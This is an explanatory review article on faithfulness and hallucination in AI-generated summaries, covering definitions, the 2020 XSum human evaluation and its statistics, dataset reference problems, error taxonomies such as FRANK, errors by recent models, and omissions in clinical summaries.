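# Faithfulness and hallucination in summaries and other generated text: types of error, audit methods, and what repeated generation does

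## What it means for generated text to be faithful

A summary is faithful to a document if the document supports every statement in it. Faithfulness has become a pressing concern because people now use language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict how a passage continues, to condense reports and records they will not read in full. These models mostly produce abstractive summaries, which shorten the document using new words, while the older extractive summaries consist of sentences copied from it. Rewording can introduce content that has no basis in the document. Researchers call this hallucination, a term borrowed from psychology, where it means a perception that feels real but has no outside stimulus.

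A model generates a summary one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It takes in the source document S and the summary so far, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole summary y is the product of these steps:

P(y | S) = P(y₁ | S) × P(y₂ | y₁, S) × … × P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, S)

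Every factor depends on the source, so most of the output relates to it. But each factor measures only how likely a word is to come next, and the source may not support a likely word. No step checks the finished sentence against the source.

Training does not necessarily make a model faithful. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues pointed out in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) that developers usually trained summarisation systems to give high probability to each word of a reference summary, the human-written summary that a dataset pairs with a document. Under that objective, a model that gives some probability to a wrong first name receives about the same penalty as one that gives equal probability to a harmless synonym. If the human writer included a detail from outside the document, the training rewards the model for doing the same.

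### Goldsmith, Goldwin and Khan

The stock example, from the same paper, is a BBC article reporting that Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative member of parliament, has won 70% of 9,227 votes in an online ballot to become his party's candidate for mayor of London. The article names Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival and Boris Johnson as the sitting mayor. Maynez and colleagues show one-sentence summaries of it by five models of the time. One was correct: "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election." Another began with "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". A third described "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" as already elected, and a fourth described a Conservative called Zac Goldwin as trying to become Labour's candidate in the 2016 election.

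The Khan error is an intrinsic hallucination. The article mentions Khan, London and the office of mayor, but the model combined them into a claim the article does not support. "Nigel" is an extrinsic hallucination, meaning added material that nobody could infer from the source. The model probably added it because the article mentions supporters of UKIP, whose best-known leader was Nigel Farage, and "Nigel" is a very likely continuation after "UKIP leader".

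"2016" is also extrinsic because the year is not in the article, but it happens to be correct and appears in the journalist's reference summary. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination, meaning information that is true but missing from the document. The sentence containing it is still false, because there was no Conservative MP named Zac Goldwin. Since one sentence can contain both a true addition and a false one, it matters whether an auditor judges spans of text or whole summaries.

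### Support and truth

Faithfulness describes how an output relates to its source document, whereas an output is factual if every statement in it is true, whether or not the statement appears in the source. Researchers who study question answering often use the term truthfulness for much the same property as factuality in models that answer from what they learned in training, without a source document.

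A generated statement can be true or false whether or not its source supports it, which gives four combinations. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, built test cases from a news story about a woman whom Belfast police arrested and charged with murder. They added a description of Belfast, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, to a correct summary. Three of the four cells below come from these test cases. The fourth adapts an example from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), in which a hypothetical source passage contains a mistake.

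| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the source | The woman faces a murder charge | "Water has a smell", repeated from a passage that contains this error |
| Not supported | Belfast is "a city of the United Kingdom" | Belfast is "a city in America" |

Support is usually defined as entailment, a relation from logic. Text A entails text B, written A ⊨ B, if the truth of A guarantees the truth of B. Under this definition, a summary is faithful if its source entails it.

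van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, asks the question in both directions. Suppose a program must put into words three facts about a restaurant: it is a restaurant, it serves Italian food, it is cheap. "An Italian restaurant" follows from the facts, but the facts do not follow from it, so the output is too weak and something is missing. "An affordable veggie Italian restaurant" is too strong. With "a veggie restaurant" neither follows from the other, and "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" contradicts the input outright. A program that has to express everything in its input should pass in both directions. For a summary only the first direction makes sense as it stands, because leaving things out is the point of the exercise. It follows that entailment alone sets no limit on what a summary may omit.

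### One word, several meanings

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) give the most widely used definitions in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*. They define hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and treat faithfulness as its opposite. They also warn that researchers use these terms loosely. Some papers treat the source document as the "fact", so they use "factuality" for what others call faithfulness.

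The survey by Ji and colleagues takes its two subtypes from earlier work, including that of Maynez and colleagues, but defines them differently. Ji and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source can neither confirm nor refute it. Maynez and colleagues sorted hallucinations by whether the material came from the source. The two tests often agree, but not on the best-known examples. The Goldsmith article neither confirms nor rules out that Sadiq Khan was once mayor, so the model case of an intrinsic error becomes extrinsic under the survey's definition. The survey's own example of an intrinsic error is a summary that dates the approval of an Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the source says 2019. Strict sorting by origin would arguably make this error extrinsic, because 2021 doesn't appear in the source. Anyone comparing two published counts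 of "intrinsic" errors needs to know which test the annotators applied.

The meaning of faithfulness also varies by task, because the source changes. In summarisation the source is the document. In data-to-text generation it is a table. If the table gives the Houston Rockets 18 wins and 5 losses, a match report with "18-4" is a hallucination. Ji and colleagues describe tolerance for error as very low in both tasks. In dialogue the source is the conversation so far, plus any reference material the system has, and tolerance is higher because a chat partner should also be engaging. Their example of an extrinsic error in dialogue is a system that places the Pickwick Hotel in San Diego, which may well be correct, when its data give only the hotel's name and price range.

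Most of the reviewed literature on translation reserved "hallucination" for output with no connection to the source at all. For example, one system translated a German sentence about the need for stricter controls as "Blood alone moves the wheel of history". Other translation researchers apply the finer categories, and they would also count an added "happily" in a sentence about Michael going to a bookshop. The same system output could therefore seem nearly free of hallucination or full of it, depending on the definition.

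Question answering without a supplied document has no source in the original sense. Ji and colleagues found no standard definition of hallucination for this task, and report that researchers mostly use world knowledge as the source instead. That became the common meaning with general-purpose chatbots, and a part of the survey updated in January 2024 widens the term to cover departures from either the input or world knowledge. Recent work tends to separate the two again. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) and Alansari and Luqman's *HalluScore* (2026), a set of test questions in Arabic, both distinguish factuality hallucination from faithfulness hallucination. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, is an outlier because it counts even a true statement as a hallucination if no item in the model's training data supports it. That definition makes the whole training set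 the source, and few people outside the developer could check a statement against it.

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) show that whether an answer counts as a hallucination can depend on which source it is checked against. In their example, a prompt contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might well call this a hallucination, while a researcher in open question answering might not. They propose that evaluators always state what they treat as true, how much of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Each claim in the output is then judged true, false or unknown, and the output hallucinates if at least one claim is false.

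This is a useful discipline, but I doubt it covers the older definition as easily as they suggest. A claim that the document doesn't address, like "2016", would seem to be unknown, and their general rule is not to treat unknown claims automatically as hallucinations. Maynez and colleagues plainly counted it as one. The two definitions can be reconciled only by stipulating that whatever is absent from the document is false. The worked example on summarisation comes close to this, since it treats the article as a complete description of events.

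### Hard cases

Maynez and colleagues do not count paraphrases, or anything a reader can infer from the document, as hallucination, but it is hard to say where inference stops. If the source gives a temperature above 22°C, does "it's a warm day" follow? van Deemter raises this case and another from advertisements, where the added information is very probable given the input but not certain, and he leaves open whether that is hallucination. Maynez and colleagues are strict about a similar example, in which an article mentions Barack Obama and, separately, the office of President of the United States, and a journalist writes "President Obama". They count this as an intrinsic hallucination, although it was true and hardly any reader would notice. Strict entailment will flag many such sentences. A looser standard that accepts whatever is probably true given the source has a worse problem, because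 language models are built to produce probable continuations.

A source can itself be wrong. Bao and colleagues observe that if a passage claims water has a smell, a summary that says "water is odorless" is correct but unfaithful, while one that repeats the mistake is faithful but false. Studies of news summaries often set this problem aside. Qi and colleagues, for instance, assume that the articles are accurate, so any claim an article supports counts as true. That assumption is reasonable for a test set but much less so for a summary of a lawsuit, an advertisement or a retracted paper. Attributing the claim to the source partly solves the problem, since "according to the passage, water has a smell" is both supported and true.

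The hardest case for the definition is a summary that misleads even though the source supports every sentence. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, looked for this problem in summaries made only of copied text. People examined 1,600 of these summaries, which 16 systems had produced from 100 news articles, and found at least one problem in 30.3%. Some problems came from joining fragments. One system put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", which gave a false cause of death using only words from the article. This fails the entailment test if the fragments are read together. In 4.9% of the summaries, the joins were sound but the selection alone gave a wrong impression. For example, one about an eating contest could leave readers believing that the footballers and wrestlers had won.

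van Deemter connects this with what logicians call a half-truth: a speaker states something true, expecting the listener to infer something false from it. The example is a man who brags of his permanent job and does not add that the company is nearly bankrupt. Entailment from source to summary cannot catch this, because the false proposition is never in the text. Zhang and colleagues stretch the word and call all such cases "broad" unfaithfulness, while granting that one could reasonably keep them separate. Keeping them separate seems better to me. An annotator can underline an unsupported span, but there is nothing to underline when the fault is an absence, and the judgement depends on what a reader would otherwise have concluded.

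### Are true additions a fault?

A model summarising a BBC article on asylum policy expanded "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name are correct, but neither is in the article. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, use this example to argue that such additions can help readers who don't know who Juncker is. Maynez and colleagues had already accepted additions that improve a summary and are true given the document and its background. They argued that people summarise this way too. A good sports report draws on knowledge of the game, for example, and a summary for a particular audience has to reflect what that audience needs. They also acknowledged that the field had reached no consensus.

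On the strict view, any unsupported span is a fault, even if it is true. Alansari and Luqman still defined faithfulness hallucination this way in 2026. One reason for this view is that an auditor can check support using only the source document, whereas checking truth requires an outside search that may find nothing. When Cao and colleagues could find nothing online to settle whether an addition was true, they labelled it non-factual. Ji and colleagues report that most researchers treat extrinsic additions with caution because material that can't be verified from the source is risky.

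The size of that risk depends on how often additions are true, and in early studies they often were not. In 800 summaries by BART, a model of that period, Cao and colleagues found 441 names, dates and other such items that were absent from the source but true, and 421 that were absent and false or unconfirmable. A reader who could not tell them apart would have had about an even chance of picking a true one. Maynez and colleagues, who had judged whole summaries from older systems, found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. A model that knows more will get more of its additions right, which strengthens the case for tolerating them.

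A second reason for strictness, which better models do not remove, is that people often read a summary to learn what a document contains. If a witness gave no date and the summary of the statement supplies the correct one, the summary is accurate about the event but wrong about the testimony, and a lawyer would care a great deal about the difference. However, adding Juncker's title helps someone who just wants to follow the news about asylum policy. I don't think either side has the right rule for both readers, so it is sensible to record separately whether the source supports a claim and whether the claim is true, then decide how much each matters for the intended use.

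Bao and colleagues do roughly this. They label a clear hallucination "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports it and a reader would accept or welcome it. They label a hallucination "questionable" if annotators could disagree about it. On their deliberately difficult sample, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) had an unwanted hallucination in 49% of its summaries and ranked fourth of ten models. Counting questionable and benign hallucinations as well raised the figure to 84% and put the model in a tie for seventh.

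## The 2020 study that measured hallucination in news summaries

Maynez and colleagues ran the first large human evaluation of hallucination in machine-written summaries, and researchers still cite their figures. They drew 500 articles at random from the test set of XSum, a collection of BBC news articles, each with a one-sentence reference summary. Annotators checked the reference and the summaries from four systems for every article.

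All four systems had learned to summarise by training on other articles in XSum. PTGEN is a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one word at a time, with an added mechanism that copies words from the article. TCONVS2S is a convolutional network, which processes text in overlapping windows. TRANS2S and BERTS2S are both Transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. The main difference is that TRANS2S started training from random values, while BERTS2S started from BERT, a Google model already trained on a large body of general text. The researchers left out a fifth system, the one that invented "Zac Goldwin", because it scored badly on automatic measures.

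By current standards, these models produced poor text. In one TCONVS2S summary, a coal mine "has collapsed as a result of the loss of a coal mine". In a separate check, all three annotators agreed that something was incoherent in 20.3% of PTGEN's summaries and 9.5% of BERTS2S's.

### Two rounds of annotation

The annotators were fluent in English and had practised in two pilot studies. Three of them judged each of the 2,500 pairs of article and summary. They marked every span of the summary that the article did not support and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. They were strictly instructed to ignore all other aspects of the summary's quality.

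In the second round, three annotators judged whether each of 1,869 hallucinated summaries was true or false as a whole. They could consult the article, Wikipedia and Google. The researchers left the reference summaries out of this round because they were "presumably factual", so nobody measured how many of the journalists' additions were true.

Both rounds required unanimity. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked at least one of the same words, and as factual only if all three called it true. The results, as percentages of each system's summaries, were:

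| | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Faithful | Faithful or factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 26.9 | 34.7 |
| TRANS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 20.7 | 25.3 |
| TCONVS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 21.5 | 26.9 |
| PTGEN | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 24.7 | 27.3 |
| References | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | 23.1 | not tested |

In the BERTS2S row, the intrinsic and extrinsic figures add up to 81.0%, but only 73.1% of summaries had a hallucination of either type, so 7.9% had both. The last two columns differ by 7.8 points, which is the share of summaries that went beyond the article but were judged true by all three annotators. These make up about 11% of the system's hallucinated summaries (7.8 / 73.1).

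With 500 articles, the 95% margin of error on a proportion p is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/500), or about 4 percentage points for the figures in the "Either" column. BERTS2S's rate on XSum as a whole could plausibly be between 69% and 77%, given the measured 73.1%. Its lead over PTGEN in faithfulness, 26.9% against 24.7%, is too small to be good evidence of a real difference. Maynez and colleagues concluded that pretraining, the general training BERT had received, makes summaries more faithful. The most direct evidence is BERTS2S's 6.2-point lead over TRANS2S, which has nearly the same design, though the margin of error on that gap is roughly 5 points. The last column gives slightly stronger evidence, with BERTS2S 7.4 points ahead of the next-best system.

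Counting summaries also doesn't show how much of each one was hallucinated. PTGEN had slightly fewer summaries with extrinsic hallucinations than BERTS2S, but its marked spans were longer, averaging 8.5 words against 6.1. The researchers counted 12,075 words that annotators had marked as extrinsic in PTGEN's output and 9,302 in BERTS2S's.

Requiring unanimity affects the measured rate more than sampling error does. According to the table, about 1,531 of the 2,000 summaries from the four systems were hallucinated, but 1,869 went into the second round. The other 338 presumably had marks from only one or two annotators, or marks that didn't coincide. Including them would raise the overall rate from 77% to 93%. *SummaC* (2021), a benchmark for software that detects unsupported summaries, reduced the same annotations to one label per summary. Only 10.2% were labeled consistent with their articles,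 less than half the share in the original table.

The annotators agreed fairly well with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was between 0.67 and 0.73 for sorting words into faithful, intrinsic and extrinsic, and between 0.88 and 0.91 for judging truth. But other people sometimes judged the same summaries differently. In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) merged this collection with FRANK, for which crowdworkers had labelled some of the same summaries, and found 98 that one group called consistent and the other did not.

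### Were over 90% of the additions false?

The paper states that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. According to its appendix, annotators unanimously accepted as true 3.5% of PTGEN's summaries with extrinsic hallucinations, 5.0% of TRANS2S's, 7.0% of TCONVS2S's and 10.3% of BERTS2S's. The pooled share is 6.4%, so "over 90%" is correct for the four systems together. The paper also applies it to BERTS2S alone, where the erroneous share is just under 90%. The error probably comes from treating 6.6% as the factual share of BERTS2S's hallucinations, when it is a share of all its summaries.

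A bigger problem is that a summary counts as "erroneous" here if any of the three annotators did not judge it true. But split votes probably account for little of the total. Given the annotators' high agreement on which summaries were true, a rough calculation suggests that they split on only about 4% of BERTS2S's summaries.

Claims that nobody could verify may account for more. Annotators were told to call a summary factual if there was evidence for everything in it. One annotator marked as not factual a BERTS2S summary about "more than 50 pupils at a bristol academy" sent home for lack of uniform. If an article doesn't give such a number, a web search may well find nothing to confirm or refute it.

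The annotators also judged whole summaries, so the correct year "2016" gets no credit if the same sentence contains the error "Zac Goldwin". The 90% figure therefore means that a summary with an addition was very seldom entirely true, and it doesn't measure how often individual additions were wrong. Most of the rejected summaries were probably false, given how weak the systems were, but the study can't show how many.

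### Why the references did so badly

Narayan, one of the researchers behind the 2020 study, had helped create XSum, the dataset introduced in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018). The three wanted a dataset on which a system could not succeed by copying sentences. BBC articles often open with an introductory sentence that is labelled in the page's code. The researchers collected 226,711 archived articles from 2010 to 2017, removed that sentence from each, and used it as the summary of the rest.

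Journalists therefore wrote the "summaries" as the beginnings of articles. An opening sentence often tells readers who was involved and where, so the rest of the article need not repeat it. In the dataset's own example, the reference reports that a light aircraft killed a man and a child in an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. The remaining text begins "Authorities said the incident took place on Sao Joao beach", which makes sense only to someone who has read the missing opening sentence. Most of the missing facts appear further down in this article, but in many others they don't appear at all.

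Narayan and colleagues reported that 36% of the words in XSum's references are absent from the article, compared with 17% in CNN and DailyMail, two older news datasets. These figures are not hallucination rates, because a word absent from the article can still be a fair paraphrase. Tejaswin, Naik and Liu (2021), in *How well do you know your summarization datasets?*, read 200 XSum article-reference pairs and found that 54% of the references contained key names or facts missing from the article, compared with 18% for the combined CNN/DailyMail dataset. Their XSum figure is lower than the 76.9% in the 2020 study, perhaps because they looked only for key items, while the earlier annotators marked any unsupported span.

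A system trained on these pairs learns to include details from outside the article. That explains much of the extrinsic column, where all four systems come close to the references' 73.1% without exceeding it. The journalists could add true details because they knew the story, but the systems added the same sorts of detail without knowing the facts. Intrinsic hallucinations are harder to attribute to the data, because only 7.4% of references had one, compared with 17 to 20% of the systems' summaries. The difference was statistically significant for every system.

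Maynez and colleagues argued that if hallucination was a problem in single-sentence summaries, it would also be one in datasets with longer summaries, which are harder to write. The results of Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, count against using XSum this way. They paid crowdworkers to judge summaries of 100 articles from XSum and 100 from CNN/DailyMail, whose references are the bullet-point highlights on the two news sites. Three people gave each summary a yes or no for faithfulness. The table gives the share of yes ratings for the references, for Pegasus, a summarisation model trained on each dataset, and for Instruct Davinci, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions:

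| | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| References | 37% | 84% |
| Pegasus | 57% | 97% |
| Instruct Davinci, no examples | 97% | 99% |
| Instruct Davinci, shown five references | 77% | 98% |

The last two rows are the most informative, because the model is the same in both. Five XSum references in the prompt cut its faithfulness by 20 points, while five from CNN/DailyMail made almost no difference. Four other models that Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues tested both ways were also less faithful with XSum references in the prompt, although one lost only 2 points. The 97% shows that a model could write faithful one-sentence summaries of these articles if nobody taught it to imitate the references. It doesn't prove great skill, since Instruct Davinci copied more and paraphrased less than human writers did.

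The 73 to 79% rate in the 2020 study therefore applies to systems trained on XSum, and there is no good reason to expect a similar rate from a model that learned to summarise another way. The underlying problem with the references also appears in another news dataset, XL-Sum. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) used automatic checks and scored XL-Sum's references as less consistent with the articles than model-written summaries.

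### Counting names and dates separately

Cao and colleagues objected that the 2020 annotations were too coarse to separate true additions from false ones. Annotators had often marked an entire summary as a single hallucinated span. In a sample record in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for XSum Hallucination Annotations*, an annotator marked all of a one-sentence summary about the golfer Rory McIlroy, so the record doesn't show which details were hallucinated.

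Cao and colleagues instead labelled each name, date, place and number separately in 800 summaries that BART had written of XSum articles. Of the 2,838 items, 67.7% were supported by the article, and 1.9% were cases where the summary misused something from it. The remaining 30% were the additions counted earlier, some true and some false or impossible to confirm. The true ones included "Cardiff", which the annotators confirmed online, and the others included a café called "Waverley". One summary misused a detail by placing a power station in Swansea because the article mentioned a man from there.

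In the later study, slightly over half of the items BART added were true, whereas annotators in the 2020 study accepted only 6.4% of summaries with additions. These figures are compatible because BART was a stronger model and each item was judged on its own, so it could count as true even if the rest of its sentence was false. The later study also did not cover invented events and actions, which a summary can contain even when all its names are right.

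BART seems to have learned many of the true additions from XSum itself. Cao and colleagues trained one model on XSum and another on CNN/DailyMail, then compared the probabilities the two models assigned to the true additions. Many were likely under the XSum model but very unlikely under the other. The additions with the largest gaps in probability appeared an average of 2.19 times in the ten most similar XSum training articles, compared with 0.77 times for CNN/DailyMail. XSum's creators had split their articles at random, so for a test article about Jean-Claude Juncker, the training set could easily contain other articles about him that give his title. A system summarising documents on unfamiliar subjects would probably get fewer of its additions right.

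The same study used these probabilities to detect false additions. For each item it compared two quantities:

prior = P(item | rest of the summary)

posterior = P(item | rest of the summary, source document)

The article should usually make a true item more likely, even without stating it. For example, "Jean-Claude" becomes a good guess once the article mentions Mr Juncker and the European Parliament. A false item tends to have a low probability both with and without the article. The classifier gave each new item the majority label of the 20 labelled items with the most similar probabilities, and also took into account whether the item appeared in the article. It separated true from false items with 91% accuracy, compared with 81% for checking only whether the article contained the item. But when it had to sort items into supported, true but unsupported, and false, it found only 56% of the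 false ones.

Cao and colleagues then trained a summariser with a penalty for items that the classifier labelled false. The share of items rated true rose from 82.8% to 92.5%. This gain is less certain than it looks because the same classifier supplied the ratings, but two independent checkers also scored the new summaries higher.

### How later papers quote the figures

*HALT-RAG* (2025) correctly reports the 2020 study's headline finding that over 70% of single-sentence summaries contained hallucinations, but Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, give the figure as "over 30%". Cao and colleagues wrote that 64.1% of the BERT-based system's summaries contained hallucinations, but that figure covers only extrinsic hallucinations, and the total is 73.1%.

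*PrefixNLI* (2025) gives roughly the right number but misdescribes what was measured when it states that over 70% of XSum's references contain "factual inconsistencies". The annotators found that 76.9% of the references went beyond the article or misstated it. They did not check whether the journalists had their facts wrong.

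## Types of error and how often each occurs

The labels intrinsic and extrinsic do not show which part of a sentence is wrong, so researchers also use longer lists of error types. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) proposed seven categories. Five are errors in the predicate (the event or relation), the people or things involved, circumstances such as time and place, pronouns, and the links between statements. The other two are information from outside the article and grammar so bad that the sentence has no clear meaning.

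Suppose the source document is this invented report:

> The council closed Mill Bridge in March after a lorry damaged a support. Engineers inspected the bridge, then workers replaced the support. The bridge reopened to cars in June, but lorries still cannot use it.

| Category | Faulty summary | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | "The council demolished Mill Bridge in March." | The council closed it |
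| Entity | "Engineers closed Mill Bridge in March." | The council did |
| Circumstance | "The council closed Mill Bridge in June." | It closed in March |
| Coreference | "Mill Bridge reopened in June. They still cannot use it." | "They" refers to nothing in the summary |
| Discourse link | "Workers replaced the support, then engineers inspected the bridge." | The order is reversed |
| Outside the article | "The repairs cost £2 million." | The report gives no cost |
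| Grammar | "The support bridge have lorry reopened." | The sentence has no clear meaning |

Pagnoni and colleagues equate "outside the article" with extrinsic hallucination. Their other categories are mostly, but not always, intrinsic. For example, if a summary blamed the damage on a bus that the report never mentions, an annotator could reasonably call that an entity error.

### Error profiles on two news datasets

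Pagnoni and colleagues collected 2,250 summaries, written by five systems for 250 CNN/DailyMail articles and by four systems for 250 XSum articles. Three crowdworkers judged each summary sentence and chose one or more error categories if they thought it was faulty. By majority vote, 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries had at least one error.

The table shows the percentage of each system's faulty output that contained each category of error. A system's figures can total more than 100 because one sentence can contain several errors. PTGEN, the copying network from the 2020 study, is the only design in both halves of the table.

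| | CNN/DailyMail, lowest to highest system | XSum, lowest to highest system | PTGEN on CNN/DailyMail | PTGEN on XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | 4–11 | 10–16 | 4 | 16 |
| Entity | 25–56 | 24–32 | 46 | 28 |
| Circumstance | 0–13 | 11–23 | 0 | 11 |
| Coreference | 15–39 | 0–1 | 39 | 1 |
| Discourse link | 0–9 | 0–1 | 0 | 1 |
| Outside the article | 4–17 | 34–45 | 4 | 34 |
| Grammar | 10–24 | 1–13 | 21 | 13 |
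| *Summaries with any error* | 23.8–74.8 | 83.7–96.9 | 26.5 | 96.9 |

Much of the difference comes from the form of the summaries. CNN/DailyMail summaries average three sentences, so a pronoun can easily appear without the noun it refers to. This can almost never happen in XSum summaries, which are one sentence long. PTGEN also tended to copy whole sentences from CNN/DailyMail articles. Copying adds nothing that isn't in the article, but if a copied sentence begins with "he" and the sentence that names him is missing, readers can't tell who he is. On XSum, systems learned from the reference summaries to reword and to add details that were not in the article.

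Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, likewise found that errors differ significantly between datasets. An error profile therefore depends on both the system and its training data, so the XSum column does not describe PTGEN's errors in general.

A category's share of errors can also fall while errors of that type become more common. Entity errors made up 46% of PTGEN's faulty output on CNN/DailyMail and 28% on XSum. But 26.5% of its CNN/DailyMail summaries were faulty, compared with 96.9% of its XSum summaries, so entity errors affected roughly 12% of all its CNN/DailyMail summaries and 27% of all its XSum summaries.

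### How the profile changed with newer summarisers

On CNN/DailyMail, an early neural network made errors in 74.8% of its summaries, and BART, a later model with general pretraining, in 23.8%. Coreference errors rose from 15% to 33% of the faulty output but fell slightly as a share of all summaries, from about 11% to 8%. Most of BART's improvement came from reducing other errors, especially wrong entities. Pagnoni and colleagues concluded that pretraining had improved individual statements, but that links between sentences remained a problem.

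Tang and colleagues looked for a similar shift across four collections of annotated summaries. They converted each collection's labels to a common scheme that classified each error as intrinsic or extrinsic and by whether it lay in a noun phrase or a predicate. They then compared pre-Transformer systems, early Transformers, and later models such as BART, Pegasus and T5.

On CNN/DailyMail, about half of the errors were extrinsic, and the share fell slightly in newer models. On XSum, the share stayed at about 70% in every generation of models. All of these systems learned to summarise from the datasets' own reference summaries, so the steady 70% suggests that the references affected the mix of errors more than the model's design did.

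### Errors of recent models

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sources were Chinese novels, research papers, news stories, conference talks and EU laws. Annotators who saw all six summaries without knowing who wrote them rated the human ones 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness, but rated those by GPT and Claude higher for coherence.

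Automatic checks against the source alone gave a similar result on four of the five datasets. For EU laws, for example, the source supported 85% of the claims in human summaries and 78 to 80% of the claims in model summaries. The exception was research papers rewritten for the public, where the models scored 72 to 75% and the humans 69%. Human writers often explained the science with background knowledge that was not in the paper. When the checks also used the web, the human score recovered.

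None of this sorts errors by type. For that, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues offer only a case study, in which each model wrote an abstract of their own unpublished paper. The researchers found eight errors in the five abstracts:

- Two inverted findings. GPT named Claude as the model closest to the human summaries, when it was GPT.
- Two errors with numbers. Claude counted eight linguistic measures instead of seven, and Qwen attached an invented range, 0.08 to 0.13, to one of the fact-checking methods.
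- Three wrong names or terms. Gemini, for instance, turned a method called FaStFact into "FactCheck".
- One unsupported detail. Kimi singled out GPT and Claude as having the most similar style, which the paper does not report.

All eight errors are in fluent sentences, and none is a grammar or pronoun error of the kind common in 2021. A reader would notice them only by looking up the particular number or comparison in the paper. But eight errors in summaries of a single paper cannot show how often each type occurs.

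The other inverted finding is also debatable. According to Gemini's abstract, models that judge their own summaries mainly inflate the scores for informativeness and faithfulness. The researchers corrected this to coherence and conciseness. But in their results, adding the self-judgments changed the faithfulness score most, by an average of 0.14 points, compared with 0.08 for coherence, 0.07 for conciseness and 0.06 for informativeness. They probably meant that only the coherence and conciseness comparisons changed direction. If an error label is debatable even when researchers check a summary of their own paper, labels on less familiar documents are probably no more reliable.

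Counts by type come mostly from narrower tasks, many of them medical. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* lists 19 hallucinations in summaries at a Japanese hospital. Twelve were contextual errors, which put information in the wrong context, six were fabrications, one was a false cause, and none reversed a negation. Reviewers judged five of the six fabrications and five of the twelve contextual errors serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment.

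*Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* found that, in reports on the removal of blood clots from the brain, 45% of the hallucinations gave the wrong side for a vessel and another 31% concerned which vessel doctors had reopened. The models were small, and the reports constantly repeat vessel names and sides, which gives a model many chances to combine them wrongly.

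Fabrications also seem to be a minority of errors in at least one question-answering test. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) sorted the errors that one fairly small model made in Arabic answers. Of these, 58.9% contradicted known facts, 27.4% were inconsistent with the context and 11.1% were fabrications. Faulty logic and nonsensical or irrelevant answers together made up under 3%.

The tasks, models and category lists all differ, so these percentages shouldn't be combined into one profile of "current models". In both these results and the case study, though, the typical error is now a plausible wrong detail in a well-formed sentence. Newer category lists reflect this. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses ten categories for summaries of financial texts, including entity swaps, wrong numbers, reversed negations and invented causes. It has no category for grammar or pronouns, but it includes over-generalisation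 and the omission of qualifiers, which FRANK lacks.

### Omission

The summary "Mill Bridge has reopened" is true and tells car drivers all they need to know, but it omits that lorries cannot cross, so a lorry driver who relies on it will have to turn back. FRANK has no category for this kind of omission. When Tang and colleagues built their benchmark, they reclassified summaries as factually consistent if their only labelled faults were omissions, additions or repetition. That is defensible if the aim is to measure whether the source supports the summary, but a system can then score well by leaving out whatever is difficult.

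Medical researchers usually count omissions separately, because a missing allergy can harm a patient as much as an invented one. The review *Large language models in healthcare* lists "clinically consequential omission" beside intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* sorted the errors in summaries of 100 hospital visits into inaccuracies, hallucinations and omissions. It found that different types may occur in different parts of a summary, which matters to a doctor deciding which parts to check first.

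In the largest count here, omissions were more common than hallucinations. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from a test of model-written clinical notes. The hallucination rate was 1.47% and the omission rate was 3.45%. The Japanese discharge summaries, by contrast, had 19 hallucinations and one omission, though the omission was serious.

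Such ratios depend heavily on what counts as an omission. Every summary leaves out most of its source, so someone has to decide which facts belonged in it. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, doctors reviewed summaries of calls about people with severe heart attacks. They described more omissions, such as laboratory results and relevant medical history, than inaccuracies. They also often praised the summaries for filtering out unimportant parts of the call, though other reviewers might have counted some of those parts as omissions.

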